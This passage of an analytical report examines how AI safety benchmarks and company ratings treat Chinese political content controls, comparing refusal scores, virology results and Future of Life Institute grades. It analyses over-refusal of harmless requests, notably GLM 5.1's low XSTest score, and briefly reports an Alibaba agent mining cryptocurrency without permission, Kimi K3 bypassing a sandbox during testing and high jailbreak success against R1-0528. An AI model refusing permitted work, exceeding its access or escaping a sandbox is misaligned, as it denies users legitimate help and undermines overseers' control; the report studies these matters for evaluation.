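| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.86 | 0.92 | 65% | 0.85–0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.78 | 0.79 | 9% | 0.77–0.81 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.77 | 0.80 | 13% | 0.76–0.80 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0% | 0.38–0.42 |

Censorship doesn't explain GLM 5.1's first place. The American models close to it must have refused most of the same prompts, which suggests that many of those prompts would look harmful to an American developer too. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined most of the politically sensitive prompts that Naseh and colleagues examined. The political prompts could matter more for DeepSeek and Grok, whose scores are consistent with anything from widespread compliance to complete refusal.

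These ranges are estimates because they assume that every narrow category has the same number of prompts, which doesn't exactly fit the published figures. Weighting Opus 4.7's four part scores by number of categories gives 0.89, while the sheet gives 0.86. The table omits Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro because its figures can't all be right. Its average is 0.77, but its part scores run from 0.81 to 0.85. A rater who needs a precise answer can download the results for each prompt and recalculate.

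### GLM 5.1's other scores

An average of 0.94 looks less impressive beside the sheet's other results. XSTest measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, and a virology test measures whether it answers hazardous ones. The sheet has no results for Meta's model.

| Model | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | XSTest (higher is better) | Hazardous virology (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 98.4 |
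| GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.86 | 0.97 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.78 | 0.90 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.75 | 99.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 43.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 100.0 |

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones, according to the evaluation essay *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*. The safe prompts only sound dangerous, like a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), the source of the institute's figure, includes XSTest to catch models that refuse too readily.

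The XSTest score combines 250 harmless prompts, which a model should answer, with 200 unsafe ones, which it should refuse. A low score could therefore mean that the model refuses harmless requests or that it complies with harmful ones. A model that refused everything would score 0.44, and one that answered everything would score 0.56. GLM 5.1 scored 0.46, or about 207 correct responses out of 450. If it refused all the unsafe prompts, it answered only about 7 of the harmless ones. If it refused 81% of the unsafe prompts, matching its score on another test of plainly harmful requests, it answered about 45 of the harmless ones, or 18%.

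Over-refusal is therefore the most likely explanation, though a technical fault is possible. The sheet seems to contain at least one failed run. Gemini scores exactly 0.00 on a test of social bias, and its published average for the suite matches the mean of its other four tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's public *XSTest* dataset gives the results of 81 models on each of the 450 prompts, so a rater can check where a model went wrong.

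XSTest's safe prompts check whether dangerous-sounding words trigger a refusal. A model could answer all of them and still refuse to discuss Tiananmen, so XSTest does not measure political censorship. Qwen3.6 Max has the highest score in the table, while Frank found strong Party framing in smaller Qwen models.

### Which way the virology scale runs

The table heading in the institute's sheet marks lower scores as better, but the sheet defines the virology figure as the rate at which models refuse hazardous questions. By that definition, DeepSeek and Mistral, at 100, would be the safest models and Opus 4.7 the most dangerous.

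The figures come from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit with a public dashboard of AI test results. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains that this test measures how useful a model is at answering dual-use biology questions, and that lower is safer on the center's risk index. Opus 4.7's dashboard average is consistent with this, since 34.8 is the plain mean of its six test scores, including virology, and lower is better on the other five. The institute's written definition is therefore backwards, and GLM 5.1's score of 98.4 means that it answered almost every hazardous question.

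The questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model can troubleshoot complex laboratory procedures. Results in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* suggested that AI had already overtaken human experts in practical virology knowledge. For the refusal test, experts picked the questions a model should refuse because the answers could help someone cause harm.

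Some models from outside China also have the weakness of answering these questions. Gemini scores 99.5, the French model Mistral Large 3 scores 100, and GPT-5.5, the American model with the best AIR-Bench score, scores 84. Only Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 score below 50, and Grok's AIR-Bench score is among the lowest in the table.

AIR-Bench can miss the problem because only one of its 314 categories, with perhaps 18 prompts, concerns biological weapons. Another possible reason is that Zeng and colleagues wrote prompts that clearly break a rule, while a question about a failed virus culture reads like ordinary laboratory work. A model that reacts mainly to alarming words would refuse most of AIR-Bench and many harmless XSTest prompts but answer the virology questions. GLM 5.1's scores fit that pattern, though they don't prove that the model works this way.

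*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies a checklist to AIR-Bench. It lists as a strength that the benchmark is based on named laws and policies, which helps readers see whose values define harm. It also notes that AIR-Bench tests models in isolation with single exchanges and doesn't explain how a score translates into risk once people use a model. A single average score removes the benefit of naming the laws and policies, because readers can no longer see which government's values produced it.

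### Rescoring a benchmark

To rescore a benchmark, a rater needs the results by category, and preferably by prompt. The rater then separates lawful political requests from the rest. Requests for violence stay in the harmful set, whatever category the benchmark put them in. The rater also adds harmless requests, because a model can score well on a refusal benchmark by refusing everything.

The table shows invented results for two models on 500 requests. It includes a much larger share of political requests than AIR-Bench does, so that the effect is visible.

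| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused, of 200 | 190 | 180 |
| Lawful political requests refused, of 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless requests answered, of 200 | 120 | 190 |
| Score when refusing political requests counts as safe | 93.3% | 63.3% |
| Score without the political requests | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Score with harmless requests added and refusals weighted double | 83.3% | 91.7% |

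Model A leads by 30 points if political refusals count as safe. Removing them cuts the lead to 5 points, and adding the harmless requests puts Model B ahead by about 8. The rater would still report separately that Model A refused 90% of lawful political requests. The rubric would determine whether that refusal rate lowers the company's grade.

The choice of weights also affects the ranking, so a rater should publish the separate rates along with the combined score. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* recommends tracking four outcomes: harmful requests refused, harmful requests answered, harmless requests answered and harmless requests refused. The two kinds of failure have different consequences, since answering a bioweapons question may help an attacker and refusing a medical question leaves a patient without an answer.

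A benchmark's harmless requests should cover the same subjects as its dangerous ones, because a model's willingness to discuss cooking is little evidence of how it handles biology. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts written to look potentially harmful. For biology, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a benchmark that tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests without blocking legitimate ones. Most people who use AI for biology are doing research or studying, so refusing the whole subject would harm many of them to stop very few attackers.

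### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index on December 1, 2026 that uses much of this method. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones. Refusing harmful requests counts for more because the harms are severe, but a model that refuses everything can't come first.

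The index draws on four public tests, including a version of OR-Bench, and a fifth that Artificial Analysis wrote. The fifth checks whether a model still refuses when someone uses common tricks to get around its refusals. AIR-Bench tests this less well because it uses single exchanges.

Artificial Analysis limited this version to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, including cyberattacks, self-harm, child abuse and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where it considers the right answer a matter of judgement. It also left out data privacy, where the answer depends heavily on context. It plans to cover these subjects later.

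A Chinese developer's model could therefore refuse every question about Taiwan, or answer each with an official statement, without affecting its score. The index credits catastrophic-risk controls and some ordinary-harm controls but ignores political ones. A future version that covers ideological preference would have to decide whether to penalise political controls.

Artificial Analysis also tests open-weight models on its own computers, without separate safety classifiers, and tests closed models through their developers' services. The scores for DeepSeek and Z.ai therefore apply to the models as downloaded, without any filters the companies use in their Chinese apps. Closed models may benefit from filters on their developers' servers, which could account for part of any score difference between the two groups.

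The index covers only part of catastrophic risk. It measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but not whether the developer tested the model's abilities before release or can keep control of it. It postpones other subjects, including deception.

### Prompts in Chinese

The prompts in AIR-Bench and XSTest are in English, but most users of a Chinese company's app write in Chinese, and the language can change the result. In Frank's tests, GLM-Z1 refused questions in Chinese that it had answered in English. The models that Liu and colleagues tested evaded political requests far more often in Chinese.

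On a refusal benchmark, a judge might count an evasive answer as compliance, which would lower the model's score, or as a safe response, which would raise it. A rater who translates AIR-Bench should therefore set a rule for evasive answers in advance and apply it in both languages.

Neither experiment covered weapons or harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they can't show whether GLM 5.1 would refuse more virology questions or fewer harmless requests in Chinese. To find out, a rater would need to run the same virology and XSTest prompts in both languages on the same version of the model.

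## How published ratings have treated Chinese content controls

Between July 2025 and July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published three editions of its AI Safety Index. None has an indicator for content security or political censorship. Content controls could therefore affect a grade only through an indicator meant for something else or through a reviewer's judgement.

The table gives the Chinese companies' grades in the order summer 2025, winter 2025 and summer 2026. Alibaba Cloud joined in the winter edition.

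| Domain | Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F, D+, F | F, D, F | –, D, F |
| Current Harms | D, D, C- | D, D+, D- | –, D+, C- |
| Safety Frameworks | F, D-, D- | F, F, F | –, F, D- |
| Existential Safety | F, F, F | F, F, F | –, F, F |
| Governance & Accountability | D+, D, F | D+, D, F | –, D+, D- |
| Information Sharing | D, C-, D | F, C-, D- | –, D+, D |
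| Overall grade | F, D, D- | F, D, F | –, D-, D- |
| Overall score | 0.62, 1.12, 0.88 | 0.37, 1.02, 0.47 | –, 0.98, 0.87 |

### Failing grades with a caveat

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to both Chinese companies it rated. It cautioned that its index scores norms such as self-governance and information sharing, which matter much less in Chinese corporate culture. It also argued that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance because China already regulates advanced AI.

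The point about culture is a good reason to be careful with low marks for openness. The point about regulation holds only where Chinese rules cover the same danger. Those rules could explain why DeepSeek had no voluntary policy on pornography, but not why it hadn't published a test of its model on biological weapons knowledge.

The summer 2025 edition also urged DeepSeek to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before its next release. Two indicators that year measured how well models withstood attacks, one of them using automated jailbreaks. A model could pass the Chinese content tests, which use plain questions, and still do badly on these indicators. The institute gave no credit for passing the Chinese tests, but it marked companies down if their models failed to resist attacks.

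### Credit for what the law requires

By the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute was giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese law. It reported that they commended several safety practices that Chinese rules mandate. The institute cited binding requirements to label AI-generated content and report incidents, as well as voluntary national standards on risk management, and concluded that these gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. It also listed Alibaba's contribution to the binding labelling standards as progress since the previous edition.

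None of these examples involves testing a model for forbidden answers. The winter edition deliberately credited some legal duties but left out the largest, content security.

Z.ai's score rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's by 0.65, while the five Western companies in both editions gained 0.11 on average. The legal summary may have helped, but labelling seems to have had little effect. It counts under Current Harms, where Z.ai stayed at D and DeepSeek rose only from D to D+. DeepSeek's biggest gain, from F to C-, was in Information Sharing, which includes incident reporting.

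The institute had also dropped both indicators on resistance to attack. The panel had grown from six reviewers to eight, including the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Z.ai had let outside evaluators publish their results without censoring them, and DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks.

### Credit withdrawn

All three companies' scores fell in the summer 2026 edition. The Future of Life Institute gave each the same explanation: the rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". This probably means that the companies earned most of their marks by obeying the law, and that reviewers valued this less than voluntary work. In the winter edition, the institute had presented some of the same legal duties as a strength.

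National rules can't explain the differences between the companies, because Z.ai and Alibaba scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek under the same rules. Attitudes to regulation also didn't cause the whole decline. Z.ai's Risk Assessment grade fell from D+ to F after the company told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

Western companies also earned marks for work that the law encouraged. The institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. One of Anthropic's two main documents is called the Frontier Compliance Framework. A rater can defend treating Chinese and Western companies differently, because outsiders can read and criticise a published framework, while a Chinese filing shows them little more than a number. But this greater openness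 doesn't show that the Western companies acted more independently.

Reviewers used the phrase "complete passivity" to criticise companies for deferring entirely to the government on the existential safety of highly advanced AI, not for following content rules.

### What reviewers read about Chinese law

Every reviewer received grading sheets with the evidence on each company. In the summer 2026 edition, the sheets began with an overview of Chinese regulation and summarized the relevant rules for each domain. The table covers the overview and the four domains on tests, harms and risk management plans.

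| Part of the sheets | Chinese rules described | Mention of content testing |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Types of rule, from statutes to policy speeches | "Requirements on refusal behaviors"; the national standard as the method for filing assessments |
| Risk Assessment | A Shenzhen rule on high-risk AI, a Shanghai draft on testing models, TC260's Framework 2.0 | None |
| Current Harms | Privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content | None |
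| Safety Frameworks | A voluntary standard on risk management, Shanghai and Shenzhen rules, ethical norms | None |
| Existential Safety | Framework 2.0 and remarks by Li Qiang and Xi Jinping | None |

Content testing therefore appears only in the overview, where the institute gave no examples of what a model must refuse and mentioned neither the core socialist values nor the 31 risks in the standard. Reviewers who didn't already know the Chinese system might think "refusal behaviors" meant refusing requests such as how to make a bomb.

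The gap is most noticeable in Current Harms, the domain that measures harmful output. The institute summarised Article 11 of the Interim Measures, which covers users' data, but not Article 4, which covers the core socialist values. It also marked voluntary technical standards as "not applicable" to the domain, although China's main standard on harmful output is one of them.

The institute probably left out Article 4 because it wasn't useful background for any of the domain's indicators. It summarised the rules on privacy and watermarking because the domain has indicators for those subjects.

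The summary for Risk Assessment is accurate about catastrophic risk. It describes a draft Shanghai standard that lists dangerous abilities such as self-replication and help with biological weapons but requires evaluation only of cyberattacks. It omits the content tests that Chinese companies run before filing, which make up most of their testing.

The word "controllable" poses the same translation problem as *anquan*. Under Existential Safety, the institute quotes Xi's call for an "independent, controllable" system of AI software and hardware next to statements about keeping AI under human control. Xi was talking about high-end chips and basic software, so "controllable" more likely means that China would not depend on foreign suppliers.

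### Credit and penalties by accident

Although the index has no indicator for content security, several of its indicators touch on related work.

Labelling received the clearest credit. The sheet records "Yes" under text watermarking for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba because a national standard requires labels. Google DeepMind, which built its own watermarking system, is the only Western company with a "Yes". The institute cited no test of whether the Chinese companies' products carry the labels, and in April 2026 the CAC acted against three apps that lacked them. A rater who accepts a legal duty as evidence of labelling could, by the same reasoning, credit every Chinese chatbot with a tested refusal rate.

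The institute applied a different rule to outside testing. The sheet lists pre-release tests by government institutes for Anthropic (in Britain) and OpenAI (in Britain and the United States). For DeepSeek and Alibaba it records "No public mention", although Bit Wise reported that provincial officials question Chinese chatbots before launch.

A reviewer could reasonably give those tests little weight, because the indicator rewards deep model access and freedom to publish, and the Chinese officials publish nothing. Their tests also appear to concern content more than catastrophic risk. But the sheet's entries for this indicator don't mention the tests, so only reviewers who already knew about them could weigh them.

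Grades in the Safety Frameworks domain may include some credit for content security. Reviewers slightly raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba for having dedicated safety teams. Z.ai described its team as a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff, whose work includes preventing jailbreaks and building safety classifiers. A Chinese company's classifiers have to block forbidden political material as well as dangerous requests, so part of this work is probably content security.

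All three companies also received a little credit for signing the industry commitments of December 2024, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". If Alex Colville is right that the signatories were mainly promising political security, reviewers unknowingly rewarded a promise about content security.

Refusing the political prompts in AIR-Bench can add very little to a company's overall score. If a reviewer weighted the nine Current Harms indicators equally, AIR-Bench would make up one fifty-fourth of that score. The 12 Chinese political categories are under 4% of the benchmark, so refusing all of their prompts instead of answering them all would add about 0.003 points on a scale that runs to 4.3.

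The sheets contain no direct penalty for censorship. Under major safety incidents, they list a DeepSeek database that exposed users' conversations and an Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency without permission during training. They also report that a Chinese government cybersecurity centre found that Z.ai's chatbot collected more personal information than users had authorised. The institute therefore used a Chinese regulator's finding against a Chinese company, but that finding concerned privacy. None of the listed incidents involves a refusal to answer a political question or a false answer that repeats the official line.

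A company can still lose marks for keeping its political controls secret. The Information Sharing domain covers whether companies publish their system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) and a specification of how the model should behave. The three Chinese companies publish neither. A developer that openly listed the subjects its chatbot must avoid might therefore score better than one that hid the same list. Google DeepMind and Meta also publish neither, so the penalty is for secrecy, whatever the hidden instructions contain.

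### What each reviewer could decide

The institute told reviewers that its summaries of laws were context and set no grading thresholds. It said it wanted them to decide for themselves whether Western voluntary commitments or Chinese draft rules were the better guide to what companies do. It also gave them no fixed weights for the indicators.

The grading scale leaves open how to treat censorship. An A in Current Harms requires "no meaningful safety failures" and "negligible harm potential", and an F means widespread failures. Under this wording, a reviewer could regard a false answer about Tiananmen as a safety failure, as a harm that the index doesn't measure, or as proof that the company's controls work. The institute acknowledges that its benchmarks miss many harms. Its examples include the erosion of users' cognitive independence and the concentration of power but not censorship, though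 a reviewer could place censorship under either.

The Risk Assessment scale has a similar problem. An F means "no credible assessment", while a D covers fragmented tests with weak validity and no external review. A reviewer could justify a D by counting the Chinese filing tests as assessments, but would give an F if only tests for dangerous capabilities counted. All three companies received an F.

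Reviewers interpreted missing evidence differently in at least one domain, Governance & Accountability. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

One reviewer's treatment of censorship could change the ranking. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one lowered a company's grade there by a full letter because of censorship, the company's overall score would fall by about 0.024, more than twice the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba. The effect could be larger because not every reviewer graded every domain.

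### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, ranks companies by the safety frameworks they publish. The Future of Life Institute uses its indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain. The indicators cover how a company identifies risks, how much risk it will accept, how it reduces risks and who is responsible for doing so. A strong framework pairs measurable warning signs with safeguards.

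The Chinese standard contains rules of the same form, such as limits on bad training data and pass marks for answers. These are clear thresholds with consequences, and the institute criticised several Western frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds. But the Chinese government sets these thresholds, and they concern content.

SaferAI's method leaves out content controls by design, since it covers what a company has published about managing frontier risks. A company's score does not rise for a good filter against fraud or fall for a filter against political criticism. This avoids confusing content security with catastrophic-risk practice, but the ratings give no information about what a model will refuse to discuss.

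SaferAI's method is also stricter than a panel with discretion, because it scores only a company's framework and has nothing to score without one. SaferAI analyzed this domain for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 edition, and both Chinese companies received an F. A year later, the institute's reviewers graded the companies using SaferAI's indicators and part of its evidence. Z.ai and Alibaba still had no frameworks but received a D- because of their signed pledges and safety teams.

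### The EuroSafeAI Alignment Index

EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) grades models rather than companies. The research group bases its index on its own test methods, the EU's AI Act and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. The four criteria are respect for human rights principles, support for democracy, historical accuracy, and avoidance of socially harmful actions. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the group calls them preliminary.

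This approach comes closest to penalising political controls by design. A model that repeats an official falsehood about the past should lose marks for historical accuracy, and one that defends restrictions on free expression should lose marks for human rights. The same rules apply to every developer, so an American model that justified an authoritarian government would also lose marks.

The index could also reward political controls by accident. Its criterion on harmful actions draws on SocialHarmBench, which tests whether a model can be led to comply with harmful social and political requests. A model trained to avoid politics altogether might do well on it. EuroSafeAI's overview doesn't explain how the index scores refusals, so it is unclear whether refusing to discuss a massacre would count as inaccurate, safe or neither.

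DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer among the 17 models' makers, and its results are ordinary.

| Developer | Models | Range of scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 79–81 | 80 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 71–76 | 74 |
| Google | 4 | 67–73 | 71 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 65–73 | 70 |
| xAI | 3 | 60–71 | 66 |

DeepSeek V3.2 scored 73, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and earned a B. That grade is hard to reconcile with the stock official answers that Naseh and colleagues got from R1, an older DeepSeek model. A likely reason is that general questions about democracy or rights seldom trigger a control that mainly affects questions about China. Averaging may also hide some of the effect. EuroSafeAI says it weights four criteria equally, but each model's total is the plain average of three scores, so at least one criterion either doesn't count yet or shares a score with another.

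DeepSeek's B is therefore not evidence that its models are free of political control. A better test would apply Liu and colleagues' method of changing only the country to questions about rights and history.

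## Arguments for crediting content controls and for leaving them out

One argument for crediting content controls is that China makes companies test public chatbots before launch. IRM UK's *How China Made AI Governance Operational* (2026), an article for companies preparing for the EU's AI Act, describes filing with regulators as a required step before release. The CAC had accepted 868 large-model services by April 2026 and 1,245 by the end of October. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a generative AI product needs two filings, one with the central CAC for its algorithm and one with the provincial office for the service. Officials can take a service offline if the company skips these steps, and can fine the company for serious violations.

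Western companies' promises have proved easier to drop. By December 2025, eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published the safety framework they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers mostly at Chinese universities. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. A Chinese developer can't escape the filing by revising its own policy. This contrast has weakened since January 2026, when California began requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But California, unlike the Chinese standard, doesn't set a score that a model must reach.

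Supporters of credit can also point out that most of the harms on the Chinese list are ordinary ones that Western raters also care about, and that these account for about three-quarters of the test questions the standard assigns to particular risks. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found the same mixture of political and ordinary concerns in China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules tell platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", a demand for political conformity, but they also protect delivery workers from exploitative scheduling, limit price discrimination, and forbid algorithms that lure users into addiction or overspending. The protections for workers followed public outcry after journalists and academics documented dangerous conditions. Sheehan ranks information control as the overriding goal of Chinese AI rules but treats addressing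 AI's social effects as a real second goal.

Samm Sacks (2026), a senior fellow at the American think tank New America, accepts in the Financial Times that censorship is central to Chinese AI regulation and that officials review models mainly to check that they comply with it. But she argues that some Chinese rules on other harms are stricter than Western ones. When she visited China in the summer of 2026, many technology companies told her they were worried about new companion chatbot rules, which aim to prevent self-harm and suicide. Some had withdrawn their chatbots from app stores. In September, China's highest court ruled that the makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage.

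A sceptical rater could reply that outsiders see almost none of the testing. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of 857 Chinese releases, and a filing number shows only that the regulator was satisfied. If raters gave credit for the number, every company with a filed chatbot would get the same credit, whether it had barely passed or had done far more than the rules required.

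The other objection is that the company is only obeying the law. Supporters can answer that a safeguard protects a suicidal user equally well whether the company chose it or the government imposed it. That is a good reason to credit safeguards that work, but it weakens the case for crediting the filing itself, because a rater who cares about results can test how the chatbot responds to such a user.

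### Extending the filing system to catastrophic risk

The most ambitious argument for crediting content controls is that the Chinese regulators, test methods and company staff that now deal with forbidden content could also deal with catastrophic risk.

The argument starts with the government's control over releases. China has used a filing system since 2023 to decide which models may launch, according to an August 2026 article in Compliance Week, a trade publication. The article predicts that when a Chinese model causes the kind of alarm that Anthropic's Mythos did, Beijing will extend that system instead of creating emergency measures.

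The CAC created a registry for recommendation algorithms in 2021, used it again for synthetic media in 2022, and included it in its draft rules on generative AI in 2023. Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding because it makes each new regulation easier to build. Officials also gain experience by meeting with companies. When they first met companies about their algorithms, they reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that company representatives had to explain it in metaphors. Sheehan considers such meetings awkward but probably necessary, because they help regulators find out what they need to learn or whom they need to hire.

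Zhang and colleagues describe how the next extension could work. Under the national standard, a company prepares documents on its training data, annotation rules and monitoring plans, and then tests its model against the 31 risks. They would change both steps:

1. The documents would include a frontier safety policy. It would name several dangerous-capability thresholds above the current model's level and state which safeguards the company would add on reaching each one.
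2. The tests would include evaluations of dangerous capabilities. For example, a company might have to run Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests on each new frontier model and report the results.

The regulator would approve a filing only if the company had done both.

The paper argues that this would suit existing Chinese policy. China's emergency law treats prevention as the first phase of disaster response, and the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, TC260 published emergency guidelines for generative AI that recommend automatic monitoring of user prompts and model outputs. The committee also listed self-replication and weapons among the long-term risks in its 2024 technical document, but later dropped the passage.

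Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that current measures mainly target content and security harms, not catastrophic risk, and warn that a system built partly on companies' own audits could lead to underreporting. They propose a change in the law, not a way of scoring companies, so a rater who gave credit based on their argument would be rewarding companies for tests that nobody yet requires them to run.

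Content rules may compete with work on catastrophic risk. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay for the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, Lee (2026) argues that Chinese developers worry less about future capability thresholds than about breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, which could endanger their business. That pressure makes it hard to put long-term dangers first. Lee adds that the officials and researchers who work on frontier risks appear to have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Lee gives no staffing or budget figures to show how much content compliance displaces work on catastrophic risk.

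### Do the skills carry over?

Content work and catastrophic-risk work overlap in some tasks much more than in others.

| Task | Content security | Catastrophic risk | Closest Chinese case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removing forbidden text from training data | Removing weapons and hacking material | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Testing | Checking whether a model gives a forbidden answer | Finding out what a model can do at its best | A state institute's test of code-writing models |
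| Keeping control | Screening questions and answers | Noticing and stopping a system that acts against instructions | Restrictions on the agent OpenClaw |

Filtering training data carries over most easily. TC260's Framework 2.0 recommended removing weapons material from training data, much as the content rules already required for political material. Moonshot then filtered hacking material in a similar way, with a measured effect. This is the best evidence for the argument, but nothing published links Moonshot's filter to its content-security staff or tools. The company announced the filter about two months after Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox in a British government test, so criticism from foreign testers may have mattered more than experience with censorship. Moonshot also needed to test whether the model could exploit real software, and the content standard contains no comparable test.

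Content controls and work on dangerous capabilities differ most in testing, because a refusal often passes a content test but hides the ability a capability test is meant to measure. A company that is very good at making its model refuse may therefore have to undo some of that work before it can measure how dangerous the model is.

Tests of hacking ability also look very different from questions about forbidden topics, which would not reveal whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. NIST, the American government's standards agency, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.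 Forkast, a news site, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

Strong political control doesn't seem to bring other safeguards with it. NIST found an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Its censorship rate in Chinese was close to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model the agency had tested. Yet in other American government tests, common jailbreaks drew harmful responses from R1-0528 94% of the time, compared with 8% for comparable American models. Frank also found that political and safety refusals are largely separate inside most models.

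Some Chinese institutions do test dangerous capabilities. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code. That is close to what Western developers call uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what they could do without it. The academy has worked closely with the CAC on AI governance, so some of this knowledge could reach the regulator, but the academy reports to the industry ministry and its tests are not part of the filing process.

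DeepSeek may be another case. It has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results. If the report is right, a company with long experience with content testing also runs capability tests, though outsiders can't tell whether the same people or methods were involved.

Chinese officials have also acted against software that ignored its users' intentions. In early 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data. Regulators moved to restrict its use in state companies and government offices, and an industry alliance advised organisations to monitor it and shut down anything abnormal. The government acted quickly, but it was using its authority over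 state bodies and didn't need to test a model or make a developer change one.

Many people in China apparently expect the same approach to work in a more serious emergency. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by cutting off its power, shutting down the internet and detaining the people responsible. If it noticed the problem, a government with those powers could well contain a service running in Chinese data centres, but it could do much less about open weights already downloaded abroad. The power to cut off the internet also belongs to the state, so it isn't evidence that one company is safer than another.

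Regulators have not yet extended the filing system itself to weapons or loss of control. With its new benchmark, the industry ministry is moving state testing toward data leaks and hallucinations. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, has argued with two colleagues that bureaucratic regulators are inherently limited in how fast they can respond to new technology. These points support crediting Moonshot for its filter but not crediting companies whose content teams might one day do similar work.

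### The case for leaving political controls out

Political controls have little to do with what most Western rubrics measure. Lee argues that the American debate is mostly about what a model might do and whether people could still control it, while the Chinese party-state's immediate concern is whether AI weakens its command over information, data and social order. Refusing to discuss Tiananmen doesn't make a chatbot any better or worse at resisting a request for a nerve agent, so a rubric on catastrophic risk can leave political controls out.

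A Chinese official could object that leaving content controls out adopts the Western definition of safety. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, put political security first among six categories of AI risk in a September 2026 essay. But a rater only has to state which harms the rating covers, not settle what "safety" means for everyone. A title such as "catastrophic-risk practice" would mislead fewer readers than "AI safety."

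Crediting political controls would also reward companies for obeying the state. Two companies could earn the same mark, one for stopping its chatbot from helping a fraudster and the other for stopping it from helping someone petition the government. Supporters of credit can reply that Western companies also earn marks for obeying laws. But publishing a safety framework, as California requires, helps outsiders check how a company handles severe risks, which a safety rubric is meant to measure, while refusing to help with a petition mainly protects officials.

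Supporters of exclusion are just as wary of penalizing content controls. A company can't lawfully offer a chatbot to the Chinese public without political controls, so a penalty would punish it largely for where it operates. Readers would find it hard to tell whether a low score reflected poor safety work or an authoritarian government. Sacks warns that Western commentators already use the claim that China cares only about protecting the Party as an excuse to block new safeguards in the United States. She was writing about policy, not ratings, but a score that mixed censorship with weapons testing could be used the same way.

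A penalty for political controls would partly measure developers' own choices, as well as the political system. Frank's results showed that companies under the same rules can produce models with very different amounts of Party framing. Companies also choose what to publish as open weights, and the filing rules don't appear to cover those releases. Leaving political controls out of a rating therefore hides some developers' decisions along with their government's demands.

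If a rater dismisses everything that a company files under content security, it ignores the company's protections against fraud, child abuse material and self-harm along with its political controls. A Chinese company that withdrew a risky companion chatbot would get no credit, while an American company that added a similar protection under the heading of "child safety" would.

### Crediting only ordinary-harm controls

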